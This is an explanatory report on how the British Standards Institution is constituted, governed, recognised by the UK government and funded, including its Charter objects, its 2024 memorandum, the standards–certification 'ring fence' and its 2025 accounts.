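# How BSI is constituted, recognised by government and paid for, and what this means for its AI work

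## What is BSI, and who controls it?

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It alone issues British Standards and represents the country in the international and European standards organisations. It is also a private company with a Royal Charter and no shareholders. Together with its subsidiaries (BSI Group), it employs about 6,500 people and sells certification, testing, training and advice around the world. BSI helps to write standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and also sells services to companies that want to show they meet them.

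### Standards, certificates and accreditation

A standard is a published document, agreed by consensus, that sets out requirements or guidance. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it.

BSI represents the UK at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where committees of experts from many countries write ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. BSI publishes ISO 9001 as a British Standard. It covers how an organisation runs and checks its work, not how good any one product is. For example, a small firm hoping to supply brakes to a large bicycle manufacturer may need to explain how it catches faulty parts, and firms often use ISO 9001 to do so.

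The firm can buy the document and follow it without being audited. If the manufacturer wants proof, the firm pays an outside body to send auditors, and the body issues a certificate if they are satisfied. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Certification, testing and inspection are all forms of conformity assessment, which means checking whether something meets stated requirements. BSI competes with other firms for this business. BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* reports 20,517 clients with its ISO 9001 certificates.

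Accreditation formally confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial. In the UK it comes from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a separate organisation. BSI does not accredit anyone and needs accreditation itself. When it tests its finances against severe but plausible shocks, it includes a scenario in which it loses an important accreditation and is suspended in key markets.

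People confuse the three jobs largely because BSI's name can appear on both the standard's cover and the certificate. Different rules apply to each. BSI's *A standard for standards*, the rulebook also called BS 0, covers the writing and upkeep of British Standards but not the company's commercial activities.

### From tramway steel to a Royal Charter

BSI began in 1901 as the Engineering Standards Committee. Its early specifications covered steel sections for tramways, Portland cement, locomotives and aircraft materials, according to *British Standards Institution*, a history page from the Institution of Civil Engineers. The page dates the Kitemark, the symbol that a product or service meets a standard, to 1903, so BSI has handled both standards and marks of conformity almost from the start.

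The Charter followed in 1929. ICE dates the change of name to BSI to the same year, while Kooperation international's *BSI Britisches Institut für Normung*, a page on a German research portal, gives 1931. The later date fits better with BSI's own website, where BSI names the British Engineering Standards Association as the Charter's first holder.

BSI later petitioned for supplemental charters in 1968 and 1974 (The London Gazette, 1968; The London Gazette, 1974). Its consolidated Charter dates from 1981 and was amended in 1989, 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2008. The 1998 amendments are the most relevant to the present company. A minister, John Battle, told Parliament that their main aim was to let BSI expand its commercial activities (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 February 1998 vol 306 c512W*, 1998). BSI's managers had drafted the changes and consulted the government. The members were to vote on them that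 month and, if they approved, the text would go to the Privy Council, the body of senior politicians and others that formally advises the monarch.

### What the Charter does

A Royal Charter gives an organisation its own legal personality, much as registration under the Companies Acts does for an ordinary company. It also states the organisation's purposes and lets it run its own affairs. It does not put the organisation under supervision. According to the Privy Council Office's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters*, the Privy Council cannot investigate a chartered body, take a view on a dispute about it or order it to change its constitution. Someone who thinks BSI has broken its Charter must complain to BSI and, if that fails, go to court. BSI calls its Charter "essentially an enabling document" that imposes few specific duties.

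Ministers can block changes that BSI wants to make to its charter or bye-laws (the more detailed rules under the charter), but they cannot use the usual amendment process to impose changes it does not want. The Privy Council Office's *Amending a Royal Charter or Byelaws* describes that process. A chartered body sends a draft to the Privy Council Office, which passes it to advisers in the departments concerned. The body's members then pass a resolution, or the body completes whatever other procedure its charter requires, and the responsible Secretary of State recommends approval. The King approves charter changes at a meeting of the Privy Council, while the Privy Council itself approves bye-law changes by correspondence.

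Revoking a charter is harder still. The Privy Council Office knows of no charter being revoked since the reign of Charles II, and believes that revoking one without the holder's consent might require an Act of Parliament. A third party could ask a court to declare a charter forfeit, but the last such case was in 1853.

### The objects and the proviso

Article 3 of the Charter states what BSI is for. The text appears in Schedule 1 of BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK government, the non-binding agreement of September 2024 that recognises BSI as national standards body. In shortened form, the objects are:

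- **3(a)** to co-ordinate the efforts of companies and people to improve, standardise and simplify products, processes and management systems, and to end the waste of making needless varieties of the same article;
- **3(b)** to set up, sell and distribute standards, promote their adoption and revise them as experience requires;
- **3(c)** to register marks in BSI's name, and to apply them or license others to do so;
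- **3(d)** to sell assessment, inspection, testing, certification, training, consultancy and arbitration;
- **3(e)** to take action to protect BSI's objects or interests.

Object 3(d) is the only one with a condition attached, which is that BSI may not pursue it "in a manner that would prejudice the objects" in (a) to (c). This proviso is the most important sentence in the Charter for judging BSI's commercial work, because it puts standards and marks ahead of the sale of services. But it does not limit how large the services business may grow or require BSI to run it through a separate company. It also does not define "prejudice" or name anyone to judge it. Day to day, BSI's own Board makes that judgement.

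The schedule is headed "1998", and the Charter changed again in 2008, but the objects probably did not. The government and BSI list the 2008 amendment in Article 1.1 of the memorandum, then present Schedule 1 as a copy of the objects in that same amended Charter. The memorandum's definition of BSI's national role also relies on paragraphs (a) to (e) as the schedule prints them. Both parties were clearly treating the 1998 wording as current in 2024.

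### A company that nobody owns

BSI has no share capital. It can make a profit, but it has no shareholders to receive dividends, so it keeps the money in the business. BSI calls itself a "non-profit distributing company", which is more exact than "non-profit". No investor can press for higher returns, and no rival can take BSI over by buying its shares. The Board can still sell parts of the group, as it did in 2025 when it sold Digital Trust Consulting, a small cybersecurity and IT advice business, to GRC Solutions.

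BSI resembles a government agency, a charity and a listed company, but differs from each. A government agency works under a minister who answers for it in Parliament, whereas Battle told MPs in the 1998 answer that BSI was independent of government and that its future was "primarily a matter for its members". A charter alone would not settle whether BSI is independent. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the BBC and the British Council both have charters and are both public bodies, of different kinds. An English charity must have only charitable purposes, and the Charity Commission can investigate it, but BSI's objects include selling consultancy. A listed company can sell consultancy too, but it has shareholders who can dismiss the board or sell their shares to a bidder.

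### Members and their votes

Subscribing Members are the nearest thing BSI has to owners. According to BSI's published extract from its Bye-laws, any person or organisation of any nationality can become one by applying, being accepted and paying an annual subscription. Subscribing Members vote at general meetings. They can also put any matter relevant to BSI's objects on the agenda of the annual meeting, a right that BSI attributes to Bye-law 37.

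BSI's members hold the Chief Executive and the Board to account, but both have some control over who the members are. The Chief Executive may reject any application for membership. The Board sets the subscription and can expel a member by a two-thirds vote of those present, after 21 days' notice and a hearing.

A second class, the Committee Members, includes everyone who serves on the Board or on one of BSI's committees. Most are the volunteers who write the standards, of whom there were 12,643 in 2025. Only Subscribing Members and Board members may vote, according to BSI's *Notice of Annual General Meeting 2026* (2026). A volunteer who serves only on a standards committee therefore cannot vote on who runs BSI, unless they also subscribe or represent an organisation that does. The published extract of the bye-laws is less clear. Bye-law 6 gives votes to the same two groups but does not explicitly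 exclude other Committee Members, and it is subject to Bye-law 55(a), which the extract omits.

Few members vote. In BSI's *AGM Voting Results* (2026), no resolution drew more than 82 votes, including abstentions. Two years earlier, the annual accounts drew 101, according to BSI's *AGM Voting Results* (2024). At this level of turnout, a few dozen subscribers voting together could carry a resolution. Members can also propose resolutions. In 2026 one member, Hugh Pratt, asked BSI to speed up the introduction of its appeals framework and include "legacy issues" in it, and the meeting agreed by 63 votes to 1, with 9 abstentions.

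### The Board and the standards committee

The Board sets strategy and is responsible for keeping BSI to its Charter. Under the Bye-laws, executive directors may not outnumber non-executives. In early 2026 there were three executives (the Chief Executive, the Chief Financial Officer and the Director-General, Standards) and six non-executives, including the Chairman. The Board fills its own vacancies on the advice of its Nominations Committee. A new director then stands for election at the next annual meeting under Bye-law 8, and under Bye-law 9 a third of the others retire in rotation and stand again. Members therefore confirm or reject people the Board has already chosen. All five directors who stood in 2026 were elected, with no more than four votes against any of them.

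BSI has a further body for national standards work, the Standards Policy and Strategy Committee. Its members come from the Board, industry, government, academia and other groups with an interest in standards. In the memorandum, BSI undertakes to keep a seat on the committee for a government representative. The seat lets officials regularly follow standards policy from the inside but does not give them control, because the committee advises and reports to the Board, which appoints the committee's chair on the Nominations Committee's recommendation.

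### Does BSI answer to anyone?

BSI has no owners, a few dozen active voters and a Charter that nobody enforces, but there are some checks on how it is run. It says it applies the UK Corporate Governance Code, the Financial Reporting Council's rules of good practice for listed companies, as far as a company without shares can. It has independent non-executive directors and an outside auditor, publishes each director's pay in a long annual report, and files group accounts at Companies House, the public register.

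But the Code depends on shareholders who read the disclosures and act on them, and BSI's Board decides which provisions apply. Provision 18, for example, recommends that every director stand for re-election every year. BSI's directors stand by rotation, so each comes up for re-election much less often.

The vote on directors' fees shows how the Code works without shareholders. Members can vote against a rise, but the Board decides how to assess their objection and what to do about it. In 2025 only 70% of votes backed a 3% rise for the Chairman and non-executives. Under the Code, a company should respond when at least 20% of votes oppose a proposal, so the Remuneration Committee hired the consultants Willis Towers Watson to compare the fees with those at mid-sized London-listed companies (the FTSE 250). The consultants found BSI's fees below the lower quartile, and the committee decided to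 do nothing more. In 2026 the Board proposed another 3% rise. It passed by 45 votes to 14, so about 24% of the votes cast were against it.

Executive pay is a better guide to what the Board wants from its managers. BSI's executives gain from a higher profit, although no shareholder does. The table gives the weights BSI reported for each measure in the annual bonus and in the long-term incentive plan, which pays out after three years. Adjusted EBITDA is a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

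| Measure | 2025, both schemes | 2026 annual bonus | 2026 long-term plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | 50% | 50% | 30% (growth) |
| Revenue | 15% | 20% | 20% (growth) |
| Internal transformation projects | 15% | – | 15% |
| Client satisfaction | – | 10% | – |
| Personal objectives | 20% | 20% | – |
| Impact | – | – | 35% |
| **Financial measures in total** | **65%** | **70%** | **50%** |

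The two 2026 schemes have the same maximum value for each executive, so financial results determine about 60% of the total available, down from 65%. The same weights apply to Scott Steedman, the Director-General, Standards, who leads the national standards work. His annual bonus for 2025 was £172,521, or 49% of salary. Group profit and revenue accounted for 26 of those 49 percentage points, transformation projects for 15 and personal objectives for 8.

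No measure in the table deals specifically with standards, including their quality, how quickly they appear and who can take part in writing them. Personal objectives and the new "impact" measure, which BSI ties to its purpose of a fair society and a sustainable world, may cover some of this. The Remuneration Committee is only monitoring the impact figures during 2026 and will set targets for them in 2027.

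## What does the memorandum with the UK government give BSI, and what does it demand?

The Charter imposes few specific duties on BSI. Most of its duties as national standards body come from its memorandum with the government.

### From 1982 to 2024

The government and BSI signed the first memorandum on 24 November 1982. Hansard's *Written Answers* (1982) gives the full text, which is largely a bargain about regulation. The government promised an annual grant. It also said it would cite British Standards in regulations, where suitable ones existed, rather than write its own. In return, BSI would give priority to standards the government considered to be in the national interest, and would amend or withdraw any that might conflict with technical regulations. Standards were supposed to be suitable for certification, but the memorandum did not require BSI to keep its own certification business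 separate from its standards work.

Another memorandum followed on 27 July 1995. The government had recently reviewed its support for standards, and MPs heard in March 1994 that the review had raised concerns about BSI's relationship with its members (Hansard (1994)). The next version, signed on 20 June 2002, included a section called "The 'ring fence'". The ring fence was therefore introduced between 1982 and 2002, the same period in which BSI changed its Charter to expand its commercial activities.

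The 2002 memorandum was replaced in 2024. BSI (2024) linked the new version to questions raised by AI, quantum technology and net zero, although the memorandum does not mention AI. Signing the memorandum also seems to have become more routine for the government. A Secretary of State signed the 1982 version, a junior minister signed the 2002 version, and a civil servant, a deputy director at the Department for Business and Trade, signed the 2024 version.

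### Not binding, and not backed by statute

Under Article 1.6, the memorandum is not meant to be legally binding or to give enforceable rights to anyone else. Neither BSI nor the government can therefore take the other to court over it, and a rival certifier or a consumer group could not rely on it in court either. The parties say only that they intend to comply with its terms and spirit. BSI acknowledges that its status has no statutory backing.

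Article 9.1 lets either side end the arrangement after consulting the other and giving at least a year's notice. The 1982 version required only consultation, and in the 2002 version the notice only had to be "reasonable". A year would leave some time to find a successor, but the memorandum is non-binding, so neither side is legally obliged to give that notice.

### What changed after 2002

BSI still publishes the 2002 text. Much of the wording carried over into 2024, but several changes affect the line between standards and commerce.

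| Subject | 2002 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No clause | Not intended to be binding |
| Commercial activities covered | Those that impinge, or may impinge, on the national role | Those that prejudice it, or may do so |
| Revenue from standards work | BSI takes the public interest into account | BSI ensures there is no conflict with the public interest |
| Documents that fall short of a full British Standard | BSI will not offer them in preference to British Standards that the market would accept | No such bar; BSI seeks to convert them where appropriate |
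| Purpose of the grant | Formal consensus standards | Standards work that may not happen if left to the market |
| Surpluses from standards work | BSI may invest them in commercial assets, with conditions | No clause |
| Length of losses that normally counts as serious | Three years in a row | No period given |

The duty on revenue is stricter than before, but the memorandum now covers less of BSI's commercial work, because it is harder to show that something would "prejudice" BSI's national role than that it would "impinge" on it. For example, a sales campaign that used the reputation of BSI's standards committees to sell certificates would plainly impinge on the national role, but whether it harmed that role would be debatable.

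BSI also has more freedom to sell documents such as Publicly Available Specifications, which resemble standards but are not formal British Standards. In 2002 the parties worried that these documents might not give everyone, including consumers, the full benefits of formal standards. In 2024 they said that taking part in such work is often "a good step into standardisation".

Now that Britain has left the EU, BSI no longer has to meet the requirements of an EU directive on national standards bodies, and under the memorandum it takes part in European standards policy "to the extent possible". It must also now provide standards free of charge to courts, coroners' inquests, police investigations and commissions of inquiry.

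### What BSI gains

The government recognises BSI as the national standards body for the whole UK and as the UK member of ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and two European bodies, CEN and, for electrical standards, CENELEC. The government cannot grant these memberships by itself, so BSI has to keep meeting each organisation's rules.

BSI is also the only body that can publish British Standards. The government explains its support for a "single national standard model" in its guidance page *Standardisation*, last updated in August 2025. Under this model, BSI adopts international standards as British Standards and withdraws national ones that conflict with them, so the country has one coherent catalogue.

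Some of these standards also have a legal use. If a Secretary of State designates a standard, a manufacturer that follows it can claim a presumption that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements, though evidence can overturn that presumption. Designation probably makes a standard easier to sell, and BSI and the government promise to stay in close contact about it.

In the memorandum, the government promises BSI annual financial support but doesn't specify an amount. The case for paying is that standards are partly public goods. A firm can benefit from a standard without having helped to write it, so firms are tempted to leave the work and the cost to others. When the government sets its contribution, it considers what BSI earns from standards and the benefits that BSI should get from its other businesses and from being the only national standards body. The government could therefore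 give BSI a smaller grant if its certification business is profitable.

The government also promises to respect BSI's independence and to intervene only on matters of "public policy interest". This lets ministers intervene on a wide range of subjects, because the parties' list of policies that standards support runs from economic growth and trade to net zero and national security. The promise is also subject to national security requirements, which it was not in 2002.

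### What BSI owes

BSI gives 19 undertakings in Article 4.1. BSI will follow its own procedures to help produce and maintain any standard the government needs for legislation or public procurement (4.1(vii)). Officials can ask for a standard and discuss its timing and content, but they cannot dictate the text to a committee that works by consensus. BSI also promises to consult the public on every standard and to make access easier for consumers and small firms (4.1(xv)).

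Under Article 4.1(ii), the way BSI earns money as national standards body must not conflict with the public policy interest. The meaning of that phrase depends partly on a separate statement agreed by both parties, because Article 2.1 requires them to read the memorandum consistently with that statement. An earlier statement dated from October 2000. On 24 January 2025, four months after the memorandum was signed, the government put a ten-page paper on the subject on its website. BIVDA's *Standardisation* (2025), a notice from a diagnostics trade association, records the date. In 2002, both sides had to agree to any revision of the statement. The 2024 wording is looser. It provides for a jointly agreed statement published by the government, but leaves open who must approve a revision.

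The undertaking on clarity is weaker. BSI "aims to ensure" that businesses and the public understand how it operates as the national standards body, and aims to avoid confusion with its commercial activities (4.1(xviii)). If a customer mistook a BSI certificate for official approval, that alone would not show that BSI had broken this undertaking.

In contrast to these duties, Article 4.1(xiii) requires BSI to have a business strategy that "identifies and exploits commercial opportunities" to optimise its prospects. This applies to BSI in its national role, so it mainly concerns the standards business rather than certification. The same clause requires BSI to run the standards system at least as effectively in the national interest as its counterparts in other advanced economies, allowing for differences in government support.

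The ban on conflict with the public interest limits how BSI can seek revenue, but it does not settle ordinary questions such as what to charge for a safety standard. A higher price can bring in more money for writing new standards, but it keeps some small firms from reading the standard. An MP asked the business department whether it was in the public interest for people to have to pay for safety standards. In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the department said that BSI, like most private standards bodies, recovered its costs through sales, and that many public libraries offered free access. It did not say how much restriction on access would be too much. Under Article 4.2, BSI identifies how to meet its undertakings and agrees the means with the government, so the two settle such questions between themselves.

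### The ring fence

The ring fence separates the "role of the NSB" from everything else BSI does. The role covers writing, publishing and promoting standards, representing the UK abroad, and the work that supports these activities. It includes marks such as the Kitemark only where they relate to standards rather than to the sale of certification and other services.

Under Article 5.1, BSI may spend the government's contribution only on its national role, and in particular on the activities named in the grant documents. BSI can also use commercial profits to fund standards. Article 5.5 requires BSI to keep government funding entirely separate from the financing of its other activities. Neither article prevents BSI from spending income from standards sales on other parts of the group, though the rules on investment discourage it.

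Article 5.2 requires managers to make decisions about national standards work that further the public policy interest and the interests of the people who use and depend on that work. They may not favour BSI's commercial operations, or those kinds of business in general, in ways that harm standards work or its customers. For example, the standards side could not delay a revision that its users needed because BSI's auditors were not ready to sell certificates for it. BSI must be able to show that it complies with the article however it reorganises itself.

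The two sides of BSI may still work together, but if they do so for the benefit of standards customers, BSI must offer similar opportunities to others, to the extent that competition law requires. The 2002 text called these others "non-BSI businesses". The 2024 text calls them "non-NSB businesses and stakeholders", although elsewhere in that document "non-NSB businesses" means BSI's own commercial arms. This looks like a drafting slip, since a duty to offer opportunities to BSI's own certifiers would not help their rivals.

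Article 5.3, the most direct protection for competitors, requires BSI to ensure that British Standards do not discriminate between conformity assessment bodies. For example, a British Standard for bicycle brakes could not accept test results from BSI's laboratories while refusing equally good results from another firm. For European and international standards, where BSI is only one member among many, it promises "all reasonable efforts". The 2024 text extends that weaker promise to documents such as Publicly Available Specifications, even though BSI publishes those itself. The clause covers only what a standard requires, so it does not stop BSI's certifiers from benefiting from the BSI name or from their closeness to the people who manage the standard.

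Under Article 5.4, BSI accounts for government money periodically, on the terms of the grant documents, and the accounts "may be audited". The 2002 version mentioned performance measures, but the 2024 version does not.

The memorandum has never required a separate company for standards. An older, undated BSI page says that a subsidiary, BSI Publishing Ltd, did most of the daily work under a supply of services agreement that let BSI monitor it. The 2002 memorandum likewise required written agreements, with service levels and financial procedures, wherever the Director of Standards relied on resources outside his control. The 2024 memorandum no longer includes this requirement.

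### Losses, investment and sales of businesses

If standards work makes an operating loss, BSI will "normally" cover it with profit from its commercial services (Article 6.3). The government agrees to discuss the problem only if three conditions hold:

- the losses are severe or long enough to make BSI reconsider its national standards operations;
- BSI has exhausted all other reasonable ways of stemming them;
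- setting standards for public interest reasons is a significant cause.

The discussion would be about cutting back the public interest work or helping to pay for it. Article 6.2 instead covers a structural change in the market that greatly reduces demand for standards. The government accepts that standards work cannot then rely on a "large and continuing cross-subsidy" from the rest of BSI. The two sides would jointly consider how much standards work to continue and what the government should contribute.

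When BSI invests, Article 6.5 also gives priority to the facilities, managers and resources needed for formal consensus standards. After that, BSI prefers other national standards activities to commercial ones, unless a commercial investment is "demonstrably more" in the interest of the standards body. This exception could matter a great deal, because a new certification business might earn profits that later pay for standards. BSI decides in the first instance whether the exception applies.

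BSI may sell a commercial business if the sale does not harm standards work, and should sell one if keeping it would put that work at risk (6.6 and 7.1). In a trade sale, the buyer must pay about what it would pay a company with shareholders, and none of the price may return to the buyer (7.2). This is a sensible precaution because BSI has no shareholders to object to a low price. After reasonable payments to staff and other stakeholders, the proceeds follow the same order of priority as other investment. If there is more money than standards work can foreseeably use, BSI may ask for wider Charter objects so that it can invest the rest elsewhere (7.3).

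BSI sold Digital Trust Consulting in 2025. In its account of the Board's reasoning, BSI mentions the needs of the unit's clients and staff and of its own wider client base, but not the effect on national standards work. The unit was small, and the effect may have been negligible.

### If standards sales collapsed

Imagine that BSI's standards work breaks even while its commercial businesses make £50 million a year. Customers then largely stop buying standards, and the standards side begins to lose £20 million a year. (All the figures are invented.)

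In the first year, BSI covers the £20 million loss from its commercial profit, which leaves £30 million for everything else. The government owes nothing beyond any grant it has already agreed, and BSI has to look for savings and new income. It could raise money by selling its certification business, but that would remove the profit that covers the losses, so the sale might well break the promise not to jeopardise standards work.

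If the losses continue, BSI could ask for talks under Article 6.3, but it would have trouble meeting the third condition because the main cause is lost customers. It would need to show that public interest work, such as consumer safety standards that never covered their costs, was a significant part of the problem. Article 6.2 fits better because BSI would only have to show that a structural change had greatly shrunk the market for standards, and it would not need to exhaust every alternative first.

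Even then, the government only has to enter talks. The memorandum sets no payment deadline or minimum sum, and it doesn't define "large" or "continuing". BSI would keep covering the losses during the talks. Its bargaining power would come from the government's need for a working standards body and from BSI's right to end the memorandum with a year's notice.

### Who checks that BSI complies?

The memorandum provides for no fines, arbitrator or outside complaints procedure. The ultimate sanction is the loss of BSI's recognition as the National Standards Body (NSB). BSI puts this first in its 2025 list of 11 principal risks, ahead of losing accreditation, though the list may not be in order of importance. It warns that failing to comply "could put our NSB appointment at risk". Scott Steedman, who signed the memorandum for BSI and runs its standards work, is responsible for managing this risk.

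The threat is real but hard to carry out, because the government would need another organisation able to run more than 1,500 committees and take over the UK's international seats. It could hardly do that over one biased decision or a confusing advertisement. Officials have milder options, including the terms of the grant and their seat on BSI's standards policy committee.

BSI's Audit and Risk Committee reviewed compliance with the national standards body's financial obligations in June 2025. The committee's members are non-executive directors, which gave the review some independence from management, but the committee is still part of BSI. The outside auditor, EY, examines the company's accounts, but an ordinary audit of accounts does not test whether a decision about a standard favoured the certification business.

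In 1955 a minister told MPs that BSI's accounts were open to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament (Hansard). The 2024 memorandum has no equivalent clause. BSI has published reports on its use of public money, such as the *BSI Funding Report 2016* (BSI, 2016), but these cover the grant, which was then about 6% of standards revenue. There seems to be no published independent review of the whole ring fence, whether by Parliament, public auditors or a rival certifier.

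Parliament's most visible recent involvement has been promotional. In June 2026, BSI (2026) announced that eight MPs and peers had volunteered as "Parliamentary Champions" to raise awareness of its work.

On compliance, BSI says it has an internal regulatory framework, reviews its performance at Board level and stays close to the government. That may work well for disputes between BSI and officials, but a rival certifier isn't included in their discussions. It can complain to BSI or lobby the department, but to force a change it would need a legal claim from outside the memorandum, most obviously under competition law.

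## Where does BSI's money come from, and does certification pay for standards?

Under the memorandum, BSI normally covers any operating loss on standards work with profit from its commercial services. Those services bring in most of its money, but it is hard to tell from the published accounts whether standards work makes a loss.

### What customers buy

Knowledge Solutions, one of BSI's four divisions, develops standards and sells them individually or by subscription. Customers can also pay to reproduce part of a standard, commission a new document or hire BSI to advise on the standards an emerging field needs. The division sells mainly to UK customers.

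Assurance Services is the largest division. It certifies management systems to standards such as ISO 9001 and runs training courses. Companies also hire its auditors to inspect their own or their suppliers' sites without issuing a certificate, perhaps to look for human rights abuses in a supply chain.

Regulatory Services deals mostly with products. It tests them, licenses the Kitemark and assesses medical devices. In the EU, it assesses these devices as a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to assess certain products before sale. It also assesses AI systems and how organisations manage them. Consulting Services, the smallest division, advises companies on workplace safety, the environment and supply chains, and earns almost 90% of its revenue in the Americas.

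Just over half of the group's revenue comes from outside Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and almost none of that revenue is from standards. So if certification pays for British Standards, much of the money comes from firms in America and Asia.

### Why certification fees recur

A bicycle-parts firm that wants an ISO 9001 certificate from BSI first pays an application fee, which covers a quotation and a plan for the audits. It then pays for the auditors' time, plus an annual management fee that covers assessment tools, planning and information. The certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one audit a year, so the firm keeps paying for as long as it wants to stay certified. A manufacturer that uses the Kitemark also pays for its licence every year.

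A firm that buys only the standard may not pay again until the next edition. Subscriptions make income from standards steadier, and BSI credits them for much of Knowledge Solutions' growth in 2025. A new edition can bring in money on both sides of the business, because firms buy the text and many then pay for training and audits. BSI expected to publish a new ISO 9001 in 2026 and was already offering training and self-assessments to help clients move to it.

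### The 2025 accounts

BSI reported these figures for 2025 and 2024:

| £ million | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Solutions revenue | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Assurance Services revenue | 313.9 | 309.6 |
| Regulatory Services revenue | 287.4 | 291.2 |
| Consulting Services revenue | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| **Group revenue** | **748.9** | **757.4** |
| Underlying operating profit | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Profit for the year, after tax | 43.0 | 20.7 |
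| Cash and deposits at year end | 270.2 | 225.4 |

Underlying operating profit excludes exceptional items, such as a £19.6m write-down in 2024 on the value of consulting businesses. It is calculated after deducting the cost of BSI's "Change & Transformation" programme, which replaces customer, finance and other systems. BSI spent £19.4m on the programme in 2025, down from £44.3m.

Without that saving, profit would have fallen. Profit before transformation spending dropped from £102.3m to £80.1m, partly because of higher wages, technology costs and a headquarters move. Customers also cut back on training and some consulting, and the rush to have medical devices approved under new EU rules was slowing. BSI expects transformation spending to return to its 2024 level soon. If trading stayed the same, that would cut underlying profit to about £36m.

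BSI has no debt, although it owes £43.7m on leases. Its cash exceeds three years of Knowledge Solutions revenue, so it could cover a loss on standards for some time. Not all of this cash is spare, because at the end of 2025 £7.8m was in a restricted account linked to the pension scheme, and BSI still had to deliver £46.6m of services that customers had already paid for.

### How much comes from the taxpayer?

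BSI received £7.5m in government grants in 2025, down from £8.0m in 2024. The 2025 grants were equal to about 1% of group revenue and 9% of Knowledge Solutions revenue, and were less than the £9.0m BSI earned in bank interest.

The grants are only a rough guide to what taxpayers contribute to the national role. They also fund international projects and support for innovators, so the contribution under the memorandum may be smaller than £7.5m. Public bodies can also be customers, and if a department buys a subscription, BSI would count the payment as revenue from clients rather than as a grant.

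### Does commercial profit fund standards?

BSI says it funds its national role from sales of standards and from its training, certification and advisory services. That would be true however little the services contributed. BSI's *Annual report and financial statements 2020* also says that the company reinvested 100% of its profit "in the business". But the business includes certification and consulting, so spending on a new system for auditors would count as reinvestment, as would spending on a new standard.

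Testing the claim requires knowing how much profit or loss each part of the group makes, but BSI publishes only revenue by division, not profit. International accounting rules require companies with publicly traded shares or bonds to report results by segment, and BSI has neither.

The published figures do not show whether the rest of BSI subsidises standards. If Knowledge Solutions only broke even in 2025, the other three divisions made all of the £80.1m profit before transformation spending, a margin of 12% on their revenue. If it instead had a margin of 30%, which is possible for a publisher with many subscribers, it made about £26m and the others averaged a margin of about 8%. Standards would then need no subsidy and might even be helping to pay for the rest of the group.

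A profit figure for Knowledge Solutions would not quite answer the question anyway, because the division's work does not exactly match BSI's national role. The division sells advice and helps developing countries build their own standards systems, and some of this may fall outside the role. The role also includes policy work and representing the UK abroad, and other parts of the group may bear some of those costs.

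BSI's subsidiary BSI Standards Limited is a private company, incorporated in 2011, that files its own accounts, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BSI STANDARDS LIMITED (07864997)*. According to Endole's *Bsi Standards Limited*, a summary on a company-data site, it had 386 employees and turnover of £69.8m in 2024, and its net assets fell by £1.6m. The fall could be due to a small loss or to a dividend paid to its parent.

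Endole's summary has no profit figure. A company of this size must file a profit and loss account, which would be better evidence than anything in the group accounts. But the subsidiary's profit depends on what other BSI companies charge it for offices, technology and management. The parent company also receives government grants in its own name, so the subsidiary's accounts may not include them all.

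An outsider cannot tell whether standards or certification paid for a particular project, because BSI moves spare cash from many of its subsidiaries into central bank accounts. This probably explains why BSI Standards Limited had only £61,000 in the bank at the end of 2024.

The best evidence for BSI's claim is its investment. It is preparing a new system to deliver standards in a form that computers can read and apply, known as SMART. BSI expects this project and new software for running the whole group to push transformation spending back up. Group money is therefore going into standards, but BSI does not say how much of the transformation programme's cost is for SMART, and Knowledge Solutions may have earned some of that money itself.

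BSI's claim is plausible but unproven. BSI could settle it by publishing the yearly income and costs of its national role, before and after the government's contribution, and explaining how it shares out overheads.

### Is BSI less profitable than its rivals?

At first sight, BSI's margins appear lower than those of certifiers that answer to shareholders, as they might be if BSI were giving up a lot of profit to support standards. BSI's underlying operating margin was 8.1% in 2025. Intertek, which is listed in London, had an adjusted margin of 18.1%, according to its *2025 Full Year Results Announcement* (2026). LRQA's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* gives adjusted operating profit of £73.0m on revenue of £454.2m, or 16.1%.

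The three companies measure profit differently. LRQA leaves out exceptional costs, as well as depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of things like equipment and software over the years they are used. On roughly the same basis, BSI's margin would be about 12%, or 14% without its transformation spending. That is quite close to LRQA's 16.1%, and LRQA may have treated some costs of its own transformation programme as exceptional.

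The gap between BSI's profit margin and Intertek's is harder to explain away. Intertek's margin was 15.8% after including several costs that it leaves out of its adjusted profit and lists separately, against 7.6% for BSI on a similar basis. Adding back BSI's transformation spending and exceptional items raises its margin only to 10.7%.

Standards work probably explains little of this gap. If BSI's other three divisions had matched Intertek's 15.8% margin, Knowledge Solutions would have needed to lose about £48m on revenue of £86m to bring the group down to 7.6%. A loss that large is hard to believe. The two companies also do different work. Testing is Intertek's biggest business, at 45% of revenue, while BSI has a consulting division that shrank by 15% in 2025. BSI may be under less pressure to raise its margins because it has no shareholders.

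BSI and Intertek differ much more clearly in what they do with their profit. Intertek returned £602m to shareholders for 2025 through dividends and share buybacks, although its profit after tax was £363m. BSI kept all £43.0m of its profit. This leaves more money available for standards, but BSI can also spend it on certification or leave it in the bank.

### The sale of Digital Trust Consulting

BSI's commercial businesses can also cost it money. In October 2025 BSI sold Digital Trust Consulting, part of its Consulting Services division, for £1.0m, plus £0.4m to reflect the unit's working capital. It spent £1.6m on the sale, so it raised no net cash. The unit's net assets were worth £3.2m in BSI's books, and after a small currency gain, the loss on the sale was £3.3m. Ending leases early cost another £0.8m, bringing the total loss to £4.1m.

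Under the memorandum, standards work has priority for the proceeds of such a sale, but this sale left nothing to spend. The loss on the sale and the 2024 write-down, which covered this unit and BSI's other consulting businesses, together came to about three times the 2025 government grants. Most of this was a fall in book value rather than cash leaving the company that year. Still, a commercial arm can subsidise standards only if its profits exceed losses like these.

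### Should people have to pay to read standards?

BSI's charges are controversial because the committee members who write standards are volunteers, many of them working during time their employers pay for, and because governments may then make those standards part of how the law operates. A toymaker, for example, might have to buy a standard to learn the simplest way to meet a legal safety requirement, and a parent who wanted to check the toymaker's work would have to buy it too.

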